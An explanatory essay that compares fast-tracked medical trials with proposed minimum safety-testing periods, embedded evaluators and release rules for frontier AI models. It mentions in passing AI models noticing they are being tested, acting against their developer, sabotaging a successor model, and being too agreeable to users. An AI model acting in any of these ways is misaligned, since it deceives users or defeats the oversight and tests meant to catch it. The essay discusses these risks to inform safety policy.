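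The published efficacy was 100%, with a confidence interval from 69% to 100%. Critics objected that this figure compared people who had accepted the vaccine with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including people who had refused it or were absent. People who refuse a vaccine may also take more risks or avoid health workers. Counting only those who had agreed at the outset leaves ten cases in four delayed rings, and the chance of seeing such a split if the vaccine had no effect rises to about 5%. When researchers compared everyone in the rings, vaccinated or not, the estimated protection was about 65%, with a confidence interval that included zero.

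A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2017 that the vaccine probably gave some protection but that its efficacy could be low or even zero. The trial's defenders could reply that the 65% understates the protection for people who were vaccinated, because it also counts people who never received the vaccine. A 2024 study by Sophie Meakin and colleagues supports them, estimating from records of the 2018–20 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that the vaccine was 84% effective. The fast trial's finding that the vaccine worked was correct, but the trial was too small to show how well it worked.

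#### Treatment trials that began too late

Most other trials in the 2014–15 epidemic started when it was nearly over. The WHO declared an international emergency in August 2014, but the first treatment trials began only around the end of the year. Researchers first had to choose drugs, find money, negotiate contracts, get ethical approval and prepare treatment centres, and they were still arguing about whether to use control groups. A trial of the antiviral brincidofovir in Liberia stopped after four patients. A vaccine trial there was planned for about 28,000 people but enrolled 1,500 and could not measure efficacy.

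The trial of ZMapp, a mixture of antibodies, came closest to establishing whether a treatment worked. Researchers sought 200 patients for the randomised trial but enrolled 72. Of those they could evaluate, 8 of the 36 given ZMapp died, compared with 13 of the 35 given ordinary care. The researchers calculated a 91% chance that ZMapp helped, below the required 97.5%.

In 2018 researchers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested ZMapp further rather than making it the standard treatment on the basis of this result. They compared it with three other drugs, with no group on ordinary care alone, much as Adebamowo and colleagues had suggested in 2014. They stopped the trial in August 2019, after enrolling 681 patients. About half of those on ZMapp had died, compared with about a third of those on either of two newer antibody treatments.

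### Preparing the test before the danger

Two Ebola outbreaks in Uganda show how much of the delay is avoidable. When the first, of the Sudan type, began in September 2022, there was no licensed vaccine for it. Experimental doses arrived 79 days after officials declared the outbreak, when the last known patient had already recovered, so the planned trial never started. Researchers kept the protocol and the vaccine ready, and when officials declared another outbreak on 30 January 2025, a ring vaccination trial began four days later.

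Nobody had removed a test to save those 75 days. But the outbreak had only 14 confirmed or probable cases, too few to show how well the vaccine worked. A trial prepared in advance can start quickly, but it still needs enough cases to produce evidence. Researchers could address this problem by designing a protocol that continues from one outbreak to the next.

#### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission applies the same idea to pandemics. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, proposed it in 2021, and the G7 group of rich democracies endorsed it that year. It aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took more than three times as long. To meet the target, researchers would develop and test prototype vaccines for the main virus families in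 advance, agree trial protocols, and keep hospitals and factories ready.

The mission is still a target and has not been tried in a new pandemic. Its political support has weakened. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA was the fastest technology in 2020. Work on treatments has lagged behind work on vaccines.

Critics doubt that a full efficacy trial can fit within the deadline. Pfizer's phase 3 trial took 116 days from the first injections to the application for authorisation, even with infections rising quickly. Two doses three weeks apart and two months of follow-up take more than 80 days for a single participant, not counting the time needed to design the vaccine, make it and find a safe dose. A vaccine could therefore meet the deadline only by relying on evidence that is quicker to gather, such as antibody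 levels in a small trial combined with what researchers already knew about the prototype. Large trials and surveillance would have to continue after use began.

Preparation would make that evidence stronger than it sounds, but still incomplete. Trials of Pandemrix's bird flu version, for example, did not reveal a risk of narcolepsy. The prototype also has to come from the right family of viruses. Even if regulators authorise a vaccine on day 100, it may take many more months to reach poor countries, as happened in 2021.

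### A minimum testing period for AI models

AI developers could prepare similarly, by building tests before they finish the model. Unlike doctors, they can also give the same request to a model with and without a safeguard and compare the answers. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method replays past conversations, but has a new model write the responses. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how often models misbehave, revealed new kinds of misalignment before release and made it harder for models to recognise that they were being tested. A computer can run these replays quickly without using fewer cases. But the recorded users were answering an older model, so a replay cannot show how they would have reacted to the new one. It also covers only the kinds of use that people have already tried.

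Other faults take time to appear, so some proposals would set a minimum testing period that begins before the company's own staff use the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) argues that developers should not treat an unreleased model as safe, since employees could misuse it, it could act against the company, or someone could steal it. The later attack on Hugging Face supported this argument.

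Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a specific rule. It would work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a version of the model, called a checkpoint.
2. It computes a hash of the checkpoint and files it with an outside auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
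3. For a fixed number of days, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. After that, staff may use it for other work.

The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Weaker models would be exempt.

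The hash of a model's weights changes if anyone changes even one weight, so an auditor can check, without holding a copy of the model, that the company is using the version it filed. This would address a 2025 complaint that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. However, a hash does not show that anyone ran a good test.

Wang would let the developer continue training during the wait, because blocking it would give companies a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and unused research ideas could pile up and produce a bigger jump later. She would also allow an exception in an emergency. If a harmful model was already causing damage and a newly trained one could stop it, the auditor could release only that checkpoint early, and only for that purpose. The body that set the rule would then confirm or revoke the decision.

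### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei has proposed a similar wait, but mainly to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. They can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk.

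Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles, including a limit on how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment and says may be lengthened.

He also wants companies to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October Anthropic gave this kind of access to six METR staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Evaluators who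 are already inside don't need to negotiate access when a new model arrives, which would save days, as Uganda's prepared protocol did. They can report that a company has skipped a test, but access alone does not let them make the company wait.

### Should the public use a model first?

Some writers would go further and tie a company's research to what it has released. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton (2026) argues that AI companies should use only publicly released models in their own research. He thinks secret, stronger models make it harder for outsiders to see how fast AI is advancing and add to the pressure to race. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would amend Amodei's plan to require that a model be in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor.

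Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that building the next AI is the most dangerous use of any model. He says that if a company's monitors cannot stop a user from making a bioweapon, they cannot be trusted to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model. He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because releasing a model takes a lot of work that does not help the company's research.

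But a model can be unsafe for the public and still be reasonably safe for research. A model that follows every instruction could help a terrorist, and restricting who can use it may be enough to prevent that. Patel's argument is much stronger when the company distrusts the model itself. Public use is also an imperfect test of the danger he fears most. Millions of users noticed within days that GPT-4o had become too agreeable, but few of them would give a model work that let it corrupt its successor. Users would also be taking part in a test they had not agreed to.

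*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a related case against delaying only a model's public release. Anthropic began using a version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it four months later. During such a delay, the model can speed up the company's research while governments, outside researchers and the public remain unprepared. The essay concedes that rivals could use a released model to automate their research or train their own models on its answers, and considers this perhaps the biggest drawback of release. Patel suggests that released models could refuse to do advanced AI research during the waiting period.

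### Objections to waiting

Waiting costs money and may lose a company its lead. According to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic's 14 days are far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. A law would spread the burden among American companies.

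It would not bind companies in China. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer, which is that the United States can restrain China in other ways, such as chip controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Whether it is far enough ahead depends on how long the waits would be.

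Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. These figures depend on a speculative model of something that has never happened. If they are roughly right, the 60-day rule would use up four months of any lead over China, much less than Amodei's extra year or two.

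That is a serious objection to using the wait to slow AI, but a weaker one to Wang's rule, which needs only enough time for the tests. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by Lifland and a co-author, finds that limiting the share of a company's computing power spent on making AI more capable would slow progress about as well as the wait, or slightly better. The paper considers a combination of the two ideal. A limit on computing power does not guarantee that anyone tests a particular model before staff use it, so it could not replace Wang's rule.

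The most practical objection is that the waiting period may pass without a useful test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an incomplete list compiled from developers' and testers' reports with AI help, shows how little time outsiders often get. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, but AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it would have needed a long time to develop the right experiments. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests, about twice Anthropic's 14-day wait.

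More days would have helped Apollo only if it had used them to build those experiments, or had built them before the model arrived. A waiting rule should therefore specify which tests the company must complete and what result would extend the wait. The FDA's two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines was similar, since it required follow-up of participants and not just a delay. Wang mentions waiting until a condition is met but prefers a fixed number of days. A fixed period is easier to enforce, and a company in a hurry cannot declare it complete early. A rule could require both a fixed period and a condition that must be met.

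### Which steps can people shorten?

The medical cases give fairly clear answers for most steps of testing. The answers for AI are based on a few incidents and on companies' accounts of their own work, so the last column shows where the evidence is limited.

| Testing step | Verdict | Case | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for money, contracts and approval | Safe to shorten | Uganda's 2025 vaccine trial began four days after officials declared the outbreak | Thin: developers have no agreed protocols to prepare |
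| Collecting detailed data on each case | Safe to shorten if the main outcome is clear | RECOVERY counted deaths and took other data from existing records | Thin: few AI tests have an outcome as clear as death |
| Counting enough cases to measure a benefit | Safe to shorten if cases are common | Pfizer's trial finished sooner because infections rose | Moderate for common faults, which replayed conversations can reveal; thin for rare ones |
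| Watching for late or rare harms | Shorten only with surveillance and a quick way to withdraw the measure | COVID-19 vaccines, after two months of follow-up | Thin: OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within days, but an agent can do harm faster |
| Measuring the outcome that matters | Shorten only with a confirmatory trial already under way | The HIV drug ddI | Thin: in Anthropic's experiments, a better score on one test did not mean better behaviour elsewhere |
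| Keeping a comparison group | Cannot shorten | Convalescent plasma, which more than 70,000 Americans received without one | Thin: comparisons are cheap in the laboratory, but developers have published few from real use |
| Checking the exact version that people will use | Cannot shorten | Cutter's polio vaccine | Thin: nobody knows how much a model can change before old results stop applying |
| Securing the test itself | Cannot shorten | The attack on Hugging Face | Moderate: one well-documented attack, and similar but less severe incidents at other companies |
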